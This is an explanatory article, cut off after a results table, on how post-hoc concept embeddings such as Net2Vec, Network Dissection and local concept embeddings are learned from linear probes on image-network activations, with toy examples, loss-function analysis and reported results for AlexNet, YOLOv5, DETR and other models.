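# Post-hoc concept embeddings in deep neural networks: how they are learned from examples and what they can reveal

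## What a concept embedding is and what it is built from

A post-hoc concept embedding is a small classifier, usually a linear one, trained on a neural network's internal activations to find out whether the network represents something people have a word for, such as "wheel" or "striped". "Post-hoc" means that the classifier is trained after the network and leaves it unchanged. The technique belongs to concept-based explainable AI. Poeta, Ciravegna and colleagues (2025) observe in *Concept-based Explainable Artificial Intelligence* that most explanation methods highlight the input features behind a single prediction. A highlighted patch of pixels shows which part of an image affected the prediction, but not what the network detected there. Concept-based methods try to describe what it detected in everyday terms.

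Two works on image classifiers gave the technique its present form. *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues, 2017) introduced TCAV, which works with whole images, and *Net2Vec* (Fong and Vedaldi, 2018) introduced a version that works region by region. The networks they examined are now old, but researchers still use the method. *Probing Visual Concepts in Lightweight Vision-Language Models for Automated Driving* (2026) fits linear classifiers layer by layer in models intended for cars, and *What Does Animal Re-Identification Learn?* (2026) uses such classifiers to look for sex and age in networks that recognise individual animals.

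Suppose an engineer wants to know whether a trained image classifier has learned the concept "wheel". The classifier may have classes for bicycles and cars but none for wheels, so the engineer can't tell from its outputs. If it has learned the concept, the evidence is somewhere in its inner layers.

### Layers, filters and activation pixels

A convolutional image classifier processes an image in a series of layers. Each layer contains filters, or feature detectors, and each filter produces one number for every position on a coarse grid laid over the image. Together these numbers form the layer's activation map, with one channel per filter. The vector of all channel values at one position is called an activation pixel. The last block of ResNet-50, a widely used classifier, turns an image of 224 by 224 pixels into a 7 by 7 grid with 2,048 channels, which gives 49 activation pixels with 2,048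 entries each. The vector space containing these activation pixels is the layer's latent space.

A toy layer with two filters is easier to follow. Suppose the first filter responds to curved edges and the second to thin straight lines, and that a photograph produces these (invented) activation pixels:

| | left | centre | right |
|---|---|---|---|
| top | (0, 3) | (0, 0) | (4, 0) |
| middle | (1, 0) | (5, 4) | (4, 3) |
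| bottom | (0, 3) | (5, 1) | (0, 0) |

A bicycle wheel covers the four positions at the lower right, the last of which is in deep shadow. A clock at the top right has curves but no spokes, and a fence runs down the left side.

A linear classifier multiplies each channel by a weight, adds the results and compares the sum with a threshold. With weights (1, 1) and a threshold of 5, it classifies three positions as wheel, with sums of 9, 7 and 6. It rejects the clock, with a sum of 4, and the fence, with a sum of 3. The weights (1, 1) form the concept vector. In general, an activation pixel *a* counts as "wheel" when *w·a + b* > 0, where *w* is the concept vector and *b* is a fixed offset (here −5). The vector *w* is perpendicular to the boundary between wheel and non-wheel and points towards the wheel side.

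Research on concept embeddings often uses two measures, intersection over union (IoU) and cosine similarity. IoU is the area where a predicted region overlaps the true region, divided by the total area the two cover. The toy classifier found three of the four wheel positions and marked no others, so its IoU is 3/4. Thresholding either filter alone gives at most 3/5, because the curve filter also responds to the clock. Cosine similarity, *v·w* / (|*v*||*w*|), compares two concept vectors by the angle between them. It is 1 for vectors pointing the same way, 0 for orthogonal ones and −1 for opposite ones. When Fong and Vedaldi computed concept vectors for AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, the closest to "wheel" was "bicycle", with a cosine similarity of 0.86.

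### The four inputs

The engineer needs a trained network, a layer, an example set and a restriction on the classifier.

The network stays frozen while the concept vector is fitted. Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, compare their linear classifiers to thermometers because each classifier has its own adjustable parameters but must not influence the network it measures. The choice of layer matters because a concept vector has meaning only in the latent space where it was fitted, and because colours and textures tend to be easier to find in early layers and whole objects in later ones.

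The example set is the method's only definition of the concept, so the method treats whatever separates the positive examples from the negative ones as "wheel". For region-by-region work, the examples are images with masks that outline every wheel. For whole images, a label of "wheel" or "no wheel" is enough, and Kim and colleagues ran experiments with as few as 30 images from a search engine. A common source of examples is Broden, which covers 1,197 concepts and which Bau, Zhou and colleagues assembled from several labelled datasets for *Network Dissection* (2017). Kim and colleagues point out that even a randomly chosen set of images yields a vector, so a vector is evidence only to the extent that it works on new images.

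### Why the classifier has to be simple

Most of the method's meaning depends on the restriction on the classifier. Schwalbe, Mikriukov and colleagues (2025), in *On Background Bias of Post-Hoc Concept Embeddings in Computer Vision DNNs*, explain why with a thought experiment. People can outline the wheels in a photograph, so the raw image already contains everything needed to find them. If the engineer trained a powerful classifier, such as another deep network, on the activations of a "network" that merely copies its input, the classifier would learn to recognise wheels by itself. The engineer would then have to conclude that the copying network had learned "wheel".

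The data-processing inequality from information theory makes this point precise. If *Z* depends on *X* only through *Y*, then *Z* cannot carry more information about *X* than *Y* does. If *X* is the presence of a wheel, *Y* the image and *Z* a layer's activations, then no layer holds more information about wheels than the pixels did. Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020) prove in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* that the internal representation of a sentence in the language model BERT contains exactly as much information about grammar as the sentence itself, assuming that no two sentences receive the same representation.

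A network's layers therefore change the form of the information in the input without adding to it. Alain and Bengio illustrate this by comparing a photograph of a lion with a printout of the same image file as hexadecimal code. The code holds at least as much information, but a person can't quickly recognize the lion from it.

They also measured this change of form by training a linear classifier on the output of each block of ResNet-50 to predict the image's class. The error fell from 0.99 at the raw input to 0.31 at the last block. Part of that drop is an artefact, because they first averaged each channel over the whole image, which left only three colour averages at the input but 2,048 numbers at the last block. But the error also fell from 0.77 to 0.51 across six consecutive blocks with the same 1,024 channels, even though a later block cannot contain more information about the image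 than an earlier one.

A linear classifier tests whether a concept is easy to extract from the activations, not only whether the information is present. A network that just copies its input rightly fails this test, because each of its activation pixels holds only three colour values, and no weighted sum of red, green and blue picks out wheels. Linear classifiers are a useful test because the next layer also starts by taking weighted sums of the same channels, so it can extract in one step anything a linear classifier can.

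Pimentel and colleagues reject the preference for simple classifiers. They argue that to estimate how much information a representation holds, one should always use the best-performing classifier available, because a weaker one gives a looser lower bound. This is mathematically correct, but by their own account a perfect classifier would then reveal something about language and nothing about the representation. They end by asking for a rigorous notion of "ease of extraction", which is roughly what the engineer wanted. *Conditional probing* (2021) partly provides one by measuring how much usable information a representation adds beyond a baseline, relative to a chosen family of classifiers.

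More recent work gives a strong reason for some restriction. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025) examines causal abstraction, a family of methods for testing whether a network carries out a given algorithm. It proves that, under mild conditions, any algorithm fits any network perfectly if the translation between them can be arbitrarily complicated. In its experiments, even randomly initialised networks achieved near-perfect scores. The paper supports using linear maps when there is reason to think the network encodes the features linearly.

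Even a linear classifier can score well on an easy concept when the network has learned nothing. On MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, Alain and Bengio's linear classifiers had an error rate of 8% on the raw input and 2% on the later layers of an untrained network. It therefore makes sense to compare a high-scoring classifier with the same kind of classifier fitted to the raw input and to an untrained copy of the network. A linear classifier that fails shows only that the concept is not linearly readable at that layer, so the network may still represent it. Fong and Vedaldi name linearity as the main limit of their approach.

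### Why one filter is rarely enough

An even simpler classifier would use a single filter. Researchers had found filters that seemed to correspond to nameable things, such as bicycle wheels, and Bau and colleagues made the search systematic. They scored each filter of a network against every concept in Broden and counted a filter as a detector when its IoU exceeded 0.04, a very low threshold.

AlexNet's last convolutional layer has 256 filters, too few for each of the 1,197 concepts in Broden alone to have its own. Fong and Vedaldi argue from such numbers that a network must, at least in part, represent concepts by combinations of filters. This argument is somewhat weak on its own, because people chose Broden's concepts and nobody knows how many of them AlexNet needs. Their measurements are stronger evidence. In that layer, a weighted combination of filters did at least as well as the best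 single filter for 75.7% of concepts when outlining the concept, and for 88.1% when detecting it somewhere in the image. Performance peaked at about 16 filters for outlining objects, and levelled off by about 50 for detecting most categories of concept.

A single filter can also respond to several concepts. One filter in the same layer responds to the torsos of sheep, horses and cows. In AlexNet's first layer, around 15% of the filters were each the best match for at least 20 concepts in the outlining task.

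Single filters can still be meaningful, since training evidently aligns some concepts with individual filters, though imprecisely and incompletely. Bau and colleagues applied a random rotation to the latent space of a version of AlexNet trained to recognise places. The rotation preserves all the information and, with a matching correction in the next layer, every prediction. Yet the number of distinct concepts detected by individual filters fell by 80%.

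Combining filters solves the shortage of filters but makes some concept vectors overlap, which researchers call entanglement. A space with 256 dimensions has at most 256 mutually orthogonal directions, so 1,197 concept vectors cannot all be orthogonal to one another. The similarity of 0.86 between "wheel" and "bicycle" may mean that the network has learned a sensible relation between the two, but it may also mean that a test for wheels partly detects bicycles.

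One response is to build the concepts in from the start. In a concept bottleneck model, each unit of one layer is trained to predict one named concept, and the final decision passes through that layer. This requires control over training, which the engineer with a finished classifier no longer has. The units can also carry information beyond the concepts they stand for, as Schwalbe (2022) notes in *Concept Embedding Analysis*. *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB* (2026) reports that a classifier recovered the class of a bird from one network's concept scores with 72% accuracy, whereas the true concept labels support roughly 37%. Post-hoc methods take the network as it is. In supervised methods, a person names the concept and supplies labelled examples, as the engineer does with "wheel". Unsupervised methods look for recurring patterns in the latent space, and people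 name them afterwards.

### Encoded, used, biased

If the engineer's concept vector outlines wheels well in new photographs, and much better than the same classifier does on an untrained copy of the network, then the network encodes the concept in a readable form. This doesn't show whether the network uses "wheel" to classify something as a bicycle. The engineer trained the classifier independently of the network, so it may have learned what *From Neural Activations to Concepts* (Lee, Lanza and Wermter, 2023) describes as a mere correlation between activations and concept. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) lists this as one of the two main challenges for such classifiers, along with the need for carefully chosen data.

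The third question is whether the network is biased, for instance because its representation of wheels depends on the road beneath them. The engineer has to distinguish this from bias in the example set. If nearly every wheel in the examples stands on asphalt, the concept vector can encode asphalt as well as wheels, even when the network represents the two separately.

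## How Net2Vec learns a concept vector from labelled images

Net2Vec builds on Network Dissection, which searches for single filters that match named concepts. Both methods first turn each filter's output into a map of where the filter responds strongly. Network Dissection compares each map separately with a concept's mask, whereas Net2Vec learns a weighted sum of the maps.

### Finding the best single filter

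Bau and colleagues ran the Broden images through a network and recorded every filter's activations. For each filter, they set a cut-off that only 0.5% of its activations exceed across all positions in all images. They then used interpolation to enlarge the filter's activation map to the size of the concept masks, and marked every point above the cut-off.

They scored the marked area against the mask of every concept. To get one IoU for a whole set of images, they divided the total overlap by the total combined area. The procedure needs no training, only one pass of the images through the network.

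They also asked people whether the resulting labels fit. Among filters that people could describe consistently, raters accepted the automatic label for 71% in the last convolutional layer of AlexNet, but for only 37% in the first. They accepted descriptions written by people for 91% and 82%. Part of the gap in the first layer arises because Broden has too few words for simple colours and textures. More generally, a filter that cleanly detects something missing from Broden gets a low score.

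Network Dissection finds the concept that each filter detects best. Fong and Vedaldi instead started with each concept and found the filter that detected it best. They chose the filter using training images, scored it on separate validation images, and used its score as a baseline for Net2Vec.

### Adding up the filters

Once the cut-offs are in place, every filter is either on (1) or off (0) at each position in the grid. Net2Vec gives each filter a weight, adds up the weights of the filters that are on, and passes the sum through the sigmoid function, which converts any number into a score between 0 and 1:

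*M* = σ( Σₖ *wₖ* · [*Aₖ* > *Tₖ*] ), where σ(*z*) = 1 / (1 + e^(−*z*))

Here *Aₖ* is the activation of filter *k* and *Tₖ* is its cut-off. The square bracket is 1 when the filter is on and 0 when it is off. A position counts as part of the concept if its score *M* exceeds ½, which happens exactly when the sum is positive. The weights form the concept vector. They are the same at every position, so Schwalbe describes the classifier as a convolution with a 1×1 window.

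Suppose a layer has three filters and an image has four positions, of which only the first belongs to the concept:

| Position | Filter 1 | Filter 2 | Filter 3 | Concept? | Sum with weights (1, −2, 1) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | yes | 2 | 0.88 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 | no | −1 | 0.27 |
| 3 | 0 | 1 | 1 | no | −1 | 0.27 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | no | 0 | 0.50 |

Filters 1 and 3 are each on at the right position and at one wrong one, so each has an IoU of 1/2. Filter 2 is on only at wrong positions, so its IoU is 0. The weighted sum is positive only at the first position, so its IoU is 1.

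The toy wheel classifier had a fixed offset of −5, but this version of Net2Vec has no offset. At position 4, where every filter is off, the sum is therefore 0 whatever the weights are, and the score is exactly 0.5. The position counts as background only because a score has to exceed 0.5. If a score of exactly 0.5 were enough, the IoU in the example would drop to 1/2. Fong and Vedaldi don't state the rule for ties, but they note that a vector with one weight of 1 and zeros elsewhere reproduces the single-filter method, and this is true only if ties count as background.

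Ties are probably common because few filters are on at any one position. Each filter is on at 0.5% of positions, so an average of 1.28 of the 256 filters in AlexNet's last convolutional layer are on at each position.

The missing offset also affects the weights. With an offset of −1.5, the weights (1, 0, 1) would separate the first position from the others just as well, without using filter 2. Without an offset, separating them requires a negative weight on filter 2. Both classifiers label all four positions correctly, but their concept vectors have a cosine similarity of only 0.58. A concept vector therefore depends on how the researcher built the classifier as well as on the network.

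### The loss and the training images

Training changes the weights step by step to lower a loss, a number that measures how far the predicted masks are from the true ones. Fong and Vedaldi describe their loss as a binary cross-entropy, the usual choice for yes-or-no predictions, weighted by the size of the concept. For a single image, the formula they print is:

*L* = −Σ [ α·*M*·*Y* + (1 − α)·(1 − *M*)·(1 − *Y*) ]

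The sum runs over all pixels, and *Y* is 1 inside the concept mask and 0 elsewhere. The weight α is 1 minus the average share of an image that the concept covers. (The printed formula for α omits the division by the number of images, but the paper's text makes clear that α uses the average.) If wheels cover 5% of the average image, α is 0.95, so each wheel pixel counts 19 times as much as any other pixel and the two groups have equal total influence. This correction matters because a vector that marked no pixels would still classify about 95% of them correctly.

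The minus sign at the front is essential because training minimises *L*. In the example, the concept covers a quarter of the image, so α is 0.75. Weights of zero give *L* = −0.75 and the weights (1, −2, 1) give *L* = −1.15, so the better weights have the lower loss. Mikriukov, Schwalbe and Bade (2023) state in *Local Concept Embeddings for Analysis of Concept Distributions* that they use the same loss, but they print it without the minus sign. Minimising the printed version would favour the reversed weights (−1, 2, −1), which mark the two wrong positions and miss the right one. Their vectors outline concepts well, so the sign is presumably missing only from the printed formula.

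The formula also differs from a cross-entropy, which would contain log *M* and log(1 − *M*) in place of *M* and 1 − *M*. The difference matters most for pixels that the classifier gets badly wrong, because the printed loss corrects them more weakly the worse the mistake is. The strength of the correction depends on how steeply the loss changes with the sum. For example, a wheel pixel with a sum of −5 has a score of 0.0067. The slope of the cross-entropy is then proportional to 1 − *M*, or 0.993, while the slope of the printed loss is proportional to *M*(1 − *M*), or 0.0067, which is about 150 times smaller.

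This prevents a few mislabelled pixels from dominating the training, but the loss is no longer convex. A convex loss is shaped like a bowl, so training that runs long enough reaches the same loss from any starting point. The printed loss has flat regions where training can get stuck.

Researchers who reused the method noticed the discrepancy. Schwalbe (2022), in *Concept Embedding Analysis Based Methods for the Safety Assurance*, lists two losses for Net2Vec, the "intersection loss" originally used and the balanced cross-entropy originally proposed.

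Fong and Vedaldi trained each vector by stochastic gradient descent, which adjusts the weights after every small batch of images. They used batches of 64 images, a step size of 0.0001 and a momentum of 0.9, so each adjustment carried over most of the previous one. They went through the images 30 times.

For outlining, Net2Vec used only images that contain the concept, both in training and in scoring. The negative examples for "wheel" are therefore the other pixels in photographs that also show a wheel. A wheel vector that also responds to clocks is penalised only if a clock appears in the same photograph as a wheel. Network Dissection is stricter because it also counts images without the concept, provided they have labels of the same category. A high IoU in Net2Vec is evidence that a vector can find the wheels in a photograph that contains them, but not that it stays inactive on photographs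 without wheels.

### Detecting a concept without outlining it

Many concepts have no masks. In Broden, scenes such as "bedroom" and textures such as "striped" apply to the whole image, so there is nothing to outline. For these Net2Vec has a second version, which predicts only whether the concept is present. It averages each filter's activations over the grid, without any cut-off, and computes a score from the averages *āₖ*:

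*f* = σ( *b* + Σₖ *wₖ* · *āₖ* )

This version has an offset *b*, and its training images include some without the concept. Most concepts are rare, so Fong and Vedaldi sampled images with and without the concept equally often. They also measured accuracy on a balanced set, where random guessing would be right half the time.

To find out how many filters a concept needs, Net2Vec ranked the filters by absolute weight, kept the top *F* and trained new weights for them. Retraining matters because the original weights were learned for all the filters together. With *F* = 1, the procedure also supplied the single-filter baseline for detection, which may be somewhat too weak because the filter with the largest weight in a combination may not be the best one on its own. A filter whose activations are generally small also needs a large weight to have any effect, so in this version the size of a weight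 is only a rough guide to a filter's importance.

### Results on AlexNet and other networks

Fong and Vedaldi mainly studied AlexNet trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. Broden supplied masks for 682 concepts and image-level labels for 1,189. The table gives the share of concepts for which the learned weights did at least as well as the best single filter on validation images.

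| Convolutional layer | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outlining the concept | 91.6% | 86.8% | 84.0% | 82.3% | 75.7% |
| Detecting the concept | 87.8% | 90.2% | 85.0% | 87.9% | 88.1% |

Combinations won even for simple concepts in early layers. For some colours they performed up to four times as well as the best filter.

A single filter is a concept vector with all weights but one set to zero, so a combination can always express whatever the best filter can. Where the learned weights did worse, training must have either settled on poor weights or found weights that fit the training images too closely. The decline in the first row therefore doesn't necessarily mean that single filters match concepts better in deeper layers.

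The comparison for outlining also puts single filters at a disadvantage. In VGG16, a deeper image classifier whose last convolutional layer has a 14 by 14 grid, a cut-off of 0.5% leaves each filter on at about one position per image, which is too few to cover a large object. Combinations may do better partly because they cover more of the image. The detection results are better evidence that concepts are spread over several filters, because detection uses no cut-off and combinations still did at least as well as single filters for 85% to 90% of concepts in every layer.

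The number of filters needed in the last layer varied with the kind of concept. For outlining, the peak of 16 filters mentioned earlier was only for objects, while the peak was 8 for materials and object parts and 128 for colours. For detection, about 15 filters gave close to the best performance on scenes, but materials needed many more. The peaks depend on the training method as well as on the network, so these figures don't show how many filters the network uses to store a concept. For materials and parts, performance fell when more filters became available, even though extra filters can't remove information. Fong and Vedaldi attribute this drop to less stable training.

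The first layer has so few filters that each was the best match for 10.7 concepts on average, which makes it less surprising that around 15% of them were each the best match for at least 20. In the deeper layers, a substantial share of filters were not the best match for any concept. Being the best match doesn't make a filter a good detector, since some filter has to come first even if all of them perform badly.

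An IoU pooled over a data set can hide images on which a single filter fails completely. Suppose a filter perfectly outlines a dog covering 90 pixels in one photograph but misses a dog covering 10 pixels in another. The pooled IoU is 0.9, although the IoU on the second photograph is zero. When Fong and Vedaldi computed the IoU of each image separately, the best single filters for "dog" and "train" scored zero on many images, often because no activation passed the cut-off.

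Papers often illustrate a filter with the images that activate it most, which makes almost any filter look convincing. Net2Vec instead sampled images at regular intervals along the range of non-zero scores. With the learned weights, the masks for "dog" and "airplane" were informative even near the bottom of the range, whereas masks from single filters became recognisable only further up.

Fong and Vedaldi tested whether filters that outline a concept well on their own also receive larger positive weights in the combination. The correlation was statistically significant for about 80% of concepts by the third layer, compared with 47% in the first. They therefore suggest estimating a filter's contribution to a concept by dividing the absolute value of its weight by the sum of the absolute values of all the weights.

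The pattern also held beyond AlexNet. In networks trained with class labels, learned weights outlined concepts two to four times better than the best single filter. In versions of AlexNet trained without class labels, for instance by tracking objects in video or predicting sounds, they did five to six times better. Fong and Vedaldi conclude that the networks trained without labels spread Broden's concepts over more filters.

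IoU is less reliable for comparing networks. GoogLeNet, another image classifier, scored lower than VGG16 in its last layer, which has a 7 by 7 grid, but higher in an earlier layer with a 14 by 14 grid. So IoU can be low because the grid is too coarse to trace the object, even if the network represents the concept well.

### Where training fails

The learned weights did worse than a single filter mostly on concepts with few examples. For detection in the last layer, this happened with 133 concepts. Of these, 103 had at most 20 positive training images, and all but one had fewer than 100. For outlining, most of the failures had between 10 and 100 training images, or involved objects that cover less than 1% of the image on average.

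These counts don't give the risk for a new concept, because Fong and Vedaldi don't report how many concepts with so few images succeeded. Small example sets are common in Broden, which has an average of only 38 images per scene. Still, their explanation, overfitting, is plausible. A vector for AlexNet's last layer has 256 weights, which can pick up anything else that 20 photographs of bedrooms happen to share, such as the light or the camera angle.

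When an object is tiny, a small error in where its mask falls on the grid can have a large effect on the learned weights. An object that covers less than 1% of the image takes up about one position in a coarse grid, and the size weighting makes each of its pixels count more than 99 times as much as a pixel outside it.

An engineer with 20 or 30 images should therefore compare the vector with the best single filter on images not used in training. If the filter does better, the vector is a poor description of the concept in that layer. A vector limited to a few filters has fewer weights to overfit and may be a sensible compromise. Failure to learn a good vector from so few images is only weak evidence that the network lacks the concept, since training can fail even when a single filter already detects it.

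### How practice has changed

Later work has kept the weighted sum but changed much of the rest, first by removing the cut-off. Computing the cut-off requires each filter's activations over the whole data set, which takes a lot of memory when the activation maps are large. Schwalbe rebuilt Net2Vec with and without this step, tested both versions on five body parts using AlexNet and VGG16, and found that performance changed by less than 0.01%. Without the cut-off, the weights multiply the actual activations, so a strong response counts for more than a weak one.

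She also replaced the loss, partly because computing α requires going through all the masks in advance. One alternative is the Dice loss, which is based on twice the overlap of the predicted and true areas divided by the sum of the two areas. Like IoU, this ratio ignores background that the classifier correctly leaves unmarked, so a large background doesn't outweigh a small concept and the two don't need to be balanced.

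The other alternative is ordinary cross-entropy, with logarithms and without size weighting. The best threshold for turning scores into a mask may then no longer be ½, so it needs tuning on validation images. Schwalbe found that cross-entropy does slightly better than Dice with this tuning, but worse without it. Scores trained with Dice are less reliable as probabilities. She recommends training with Adam, which adapts the step size for each weight, with a step size of 0.001 and batches of only 8 images. These settings clearly outperformed the original ones.

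Training the same concept twice can produce noticeably different vectors, which makes it hard to compare concepts by the angle between their vectors. Schwalbe addresses this by training several classifiers for a concept and averaging them. She first scales each vector to length 1, because two classifiers can draw the same boundary with vectors of different lengths, and the longer one would otherwise dominate the average. The averaged classifier performed at least as well as the individual ones did on average.

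A less successful change was to give the classifier activations from more than one position at a time. In a small traffic-sign network, a single activation pixel depended on at most 18 by 18 image pixels, too few to tell a "3" from a "5". A window of 4 by 3 positions solved this, but in larger networks the wider window brought no significant benefit. Vectors for different concepts also cannot be compared when their windows differ in size.

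Comparing masks at a larger size is more accurate but slower. Mikriukov and colleagues tested this while fitting a separate vector to each image. They scaled both the activation maps and the true masks to a common size and counted how often the fitted vector had an IoU of zero. In one layer of EfficientNet, a compact image classifier, this happened for 14.5% of images at 50 by 50 pixels, 4.5% at 100 by 100 and 0.4% at 200 by 200. At the smallest size, some objects vanish from the mask, so no vector can succeed. They chose 100 by 100, which needs a quarter of the computation of the largest size.

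Mikriukov and colleagues kept the loss without logarithms, and their results show how much its shape can matter. In one layer of DETR, an object detector, training failed for 96.6% of images when all weights started at 1, but for only 1.2% when they started at 0. The flat regions of the loss would explain this. If every weight is 1, the sums can be so large that every score is close to 1, where the slope is almost zero. Weights of 0 make every score ½, where the slope is steepest. But starting at 0 still failed for 96.7% of images in an early layer of SWIN, a vision transformer. The researchers suggest that future work use cross-entropy or Dice instead.

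### Detectors and vision transformers

The original experiments used image classifiers, but safety engineers are often more interested in detectors, which locate objects such as pedestrians. A detector may have an output for "person" but none for "leg" or "eye". Schwalbe adapted Net2Vec to several large detectors and built approximate masks for body parts from the joint positions marked in MS COCO, a data set of everyday photographs.

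She also tested DeepLabV3, a network that assigns a class to every pixel, after training it on artificial street scenes. The vectors for four body parts reached IoUs of 0.28 to 0.42 in a late layer and 0.07 to 0.12 in an early one. Two copies of the detector SSD differed considerably in how well they detected objects, and the quality of their body-part vectors differed in about the same proportion, but two networks are too few to establish a general rule.

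When two people overlap in an image, a mask of "leg" doesn't show how many legs there are, so Schwalbe also trained vectors to mark the centre of each body part or facial feature. This uses the same classifier and changes only the labels.

Vision transformers need one more step because they don't produce activation maps in the usual form. They cut the image into patches and compute a vector, called a token, for each patch. Arranging the tokens to match the positions of their patches gives a grid with one vector per position, which Net2Vec can treat like any other activation map. A common model with 16 by 16 pixel patches turns a 224 by 224 pixel image into a 14 by 14 grid.

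The rearrangement works only where tokens correspond to places in the image. This is true of the tokens in DETR's encoder, but its decoder's outputs correspond to possible objects, so Mikriukov and colleagues could study only the encoder and the convolutional layers before it. SWIN's early layers were also difficult to study because they process the image in separate windows, and parts of the same object can end up in different windows.

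Across six networks, including three with transformers, full Net2Vec vectors outlined concepts better than vectors limited to 16 filters. Single filters did worst in sample masks from EfficientNet, but that comparison is not quite fair to Network Dissection, the single-filter method. Mikriukov and colleagues replaced its cut-off with the rule they used for the other methods, under which a single filter marks every position where its activation is above zero.

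## One vector per image: how a concept is spread through latent space

Net2Vec fits one vector to all the images of a concept. This assumes that a single plane in latent space can separate every instance of the concept from everything else. When people read the vector as the direction of "car", or compare it with the vector for "truck", they usually also assume that all cars produce similar activations. The classifier doesn't require this, because two groups of cars can lie far apart on the same side of the plane. The vector may then point towards neither group.

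Both assumptions can fail. A nearby car has visible door handles and hubcaps, whereas a distant one is a small blob with two lights, so a network may represent them quite differently. A single vector for "car" then has to fit both, and if the example set contains few distant cars, it will mostly fit the nearby ones. Concepts can also overlap. If a pickup produces the same activations whether an annotator labels it "car" or "truck", no plane can put it on the correct side in both cases.

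Mikriukov and colleagues developed local concept embeddings (LoCEs) to find out how common these problems are. They fitted a separate vector to each image and then studied how the vectors were distributed.

### Fitting the vectors

The fitting starts from one image and a mask that outlines the concept in it. It works like Net2Vec without a cut-off, except that Mikriukov and colleagues minimise the loss on this image alone, in 50 steps:

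*v* = argmin *L*( σ(*v·a*), *Y* )

Here *a* stands for the activation pixels of the image and *Y* for its mask. Because a mask covers every instance of the concept in the image, a local vector can still mix a nearby car with a distant one.

Repeating this for every image gives a cloud of vectors. The average of the whole cloud is the globalized local concept embedding (GloCE). The average of one cluster is a sub-global embedding, which may correspond to a sub-concept such as "distant car". Unlike a single local vector, these averages are meant to be used on other images.

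Fitting each vector to a random group of images would be less extreme, but it would hide rare sub-concepts. If 10 out of 100 images show distant cars, a random group of 10 has less than a one-in-a-million chance of containing at least seven of them.

The fitting sometimes fails. Mikriukov and colleagues counted how often the fitted vector had an IoU of zero across 950 MS COCO images, 50 for each of 19 concepts. The table gives the percentage of these failures in three networks when all weights started at 1 or at 0. Layers are in order of depth.

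| Layer | YOLOv5, start at 1 | YOLOv5, start at 0 | DETR, start at 1 | DETR, start at 0 | SWIN, start at 1 | SWIN, start at 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 54.3 | 96.7 |
| 2 | 0.9 | 1.7 | 59.1 | 1.1 | 44.8 | 24.9 |
| 3 | 73.2 | 22.2 | 24.2 | 0.8 | 58.1 | 47.6 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 5.3 | 31.9 | 0.6 | 3.1 | 9.8 |
| 5 | 0.2 | 3.1 | 69.4 | 0.8 | 9.2 | 6.7 |
| 6 | 0.0 | 4.5 | 96.6 | 1.2 | – | – |
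| 7 | 0.0 | 2.1 | 62.5 | 0.8 | – | – |
| 8 | 0.2 | 5.0 | 0.7 | 0.2 | – | – |

Failures were less common in three other networks. With starting weights of 0, the highest failure rates were 1.2% in MobileNetV3, 4.5% in EfficientNet and 10.2% in ViT. The third YOLOv5 layer did badly from either starting point, possibly because it has the network's coarsest grid and other connections bypass it.

A method can have a low failure rate and still locate concepts poorly. In the sixth YOLOv5 layer, starting at 1 never produced an IoU of zero, but the mean IoU was only 0.16, compared with 0.62 when starting at 0. A vector that marks the whole image has an IoU equal to the share of the image that the concept covers, so it doesn't count as a failure even though it doesn't separate the concept from the rest of the image.

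Successful fits also vary somewhat. Mikriukov and colleagues added faint noise to the images (standard deviation 1% of the maximum pixel value), fitted new vectors, and correlated them with the originals. The mean correlation was at least 0.91 in every layer they tested except SWIN's last layer, where it was 0.79. With ten times as much noise, it ranged from 0.47 to 0.85. A small difference between two vectors in SWIN's last layer therefore means little.

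### An object against its surroundings

A local vector records what distinguishes an object from the rest of its image. Suppose a layer has filters for fluffy texture, sofa cushions and dogs' faces. In one photograph, a cat lies on an equally fluffy sofa, so the vector has to subtract the cushion filter's activation to outline the cat. In another, the cat sits beside an equally fluffy dog, so the vector has to subtract the dog filter's activation instead. The dog filter is inactive throughout the first photograph, so its weight in the first vector stays at 0. The table shows the resulting sums for invented activations.

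| Position | Activations | Sofa photograph (1, −1, 0) | Dog photograph (1, 0, −1) | Average (1, −½, −½) | Fitted to both (1, −1, −1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | (2, 0, 0) | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Sofa | (2, 3, 0) | −1 | 2 | 0.5 | −1 |
| Dog | (2, 0, 3) | 2 | −1 | 0.5 | −1 |

Each local vector outlines the cat correctly in its own photograph but not in the other. Their average marks both the sofa and the dog as cat, because it contains only half of each correction. With 100 different backgrounds, it would contain a hundredth of each. A vector fitted to both photographs at once, as in Net2Vec, can keep both corrections in full. The average of the local vectors therefore differs from the Net2Vec vector and usually outlines the concept less well.

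Another weakness of the averages is that longer vectors count for more. Mikriukov and colleagues take plain means, whereas Schwalbe first scales each vector to length 1.

Sensitivity to surroundings makes it possible to search for cats in a particular setting, or to find objects that are hard to tell apart from their background. But it is a confound when studying how the network represents cats in general, because two local vectors can differ even if the network represents the two cats identically. Mikriukov and colleagues suggest reducing this effect by pasting each object onto many random backgrounds before fitting its vector.

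### How well the vectors outline concepts

The main study covered six networks, two of them detectors trained on MS COCO (YOLOv5 and DETR) and four of them classifiers trained on ImageNet (MobileNetV3, EfficientNet, ViT and SWIN). DETR, ViT and SWIN contain transformers. Mikriukov and colleagues used 3,212 masks from 2,382 MS COCO validation images, covering 19 categories of people, vehicles and animals. They also used 1,449 images from Pascal VOC, a simpler dataset with 20 concepts, and 165 photographs of capybaras, which none of the networks had seen in training.

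Local vectors outlined capybaras best and MS COCO's concepts worst. Capybaras were probably easy because their photographs are mostly simple close-ups. A network can evidently have features that distinguish an unfamiliar animal from its background without having learned that animal as a concept.

The next table compares the methods on MS COCO in a fairly deep layer of each network. The scores are mean IoUs.

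| Network | Local vector on its own image | Best-matching cluster average | Average of all local vectors | Net2Vec | Single filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv5 | 0.63 | 0.58 | 0.36 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| MobileNetV3 | 0.64 | 0.42 | 0.28 | 0.37 | 0.21 |
| EfficientNet | 0.61 | 0.54 | 0.41 | 0.50 | 0.20 |
| DETR | 0.68 | 0.61 | 0.45 | 0.56 | 0.19 |
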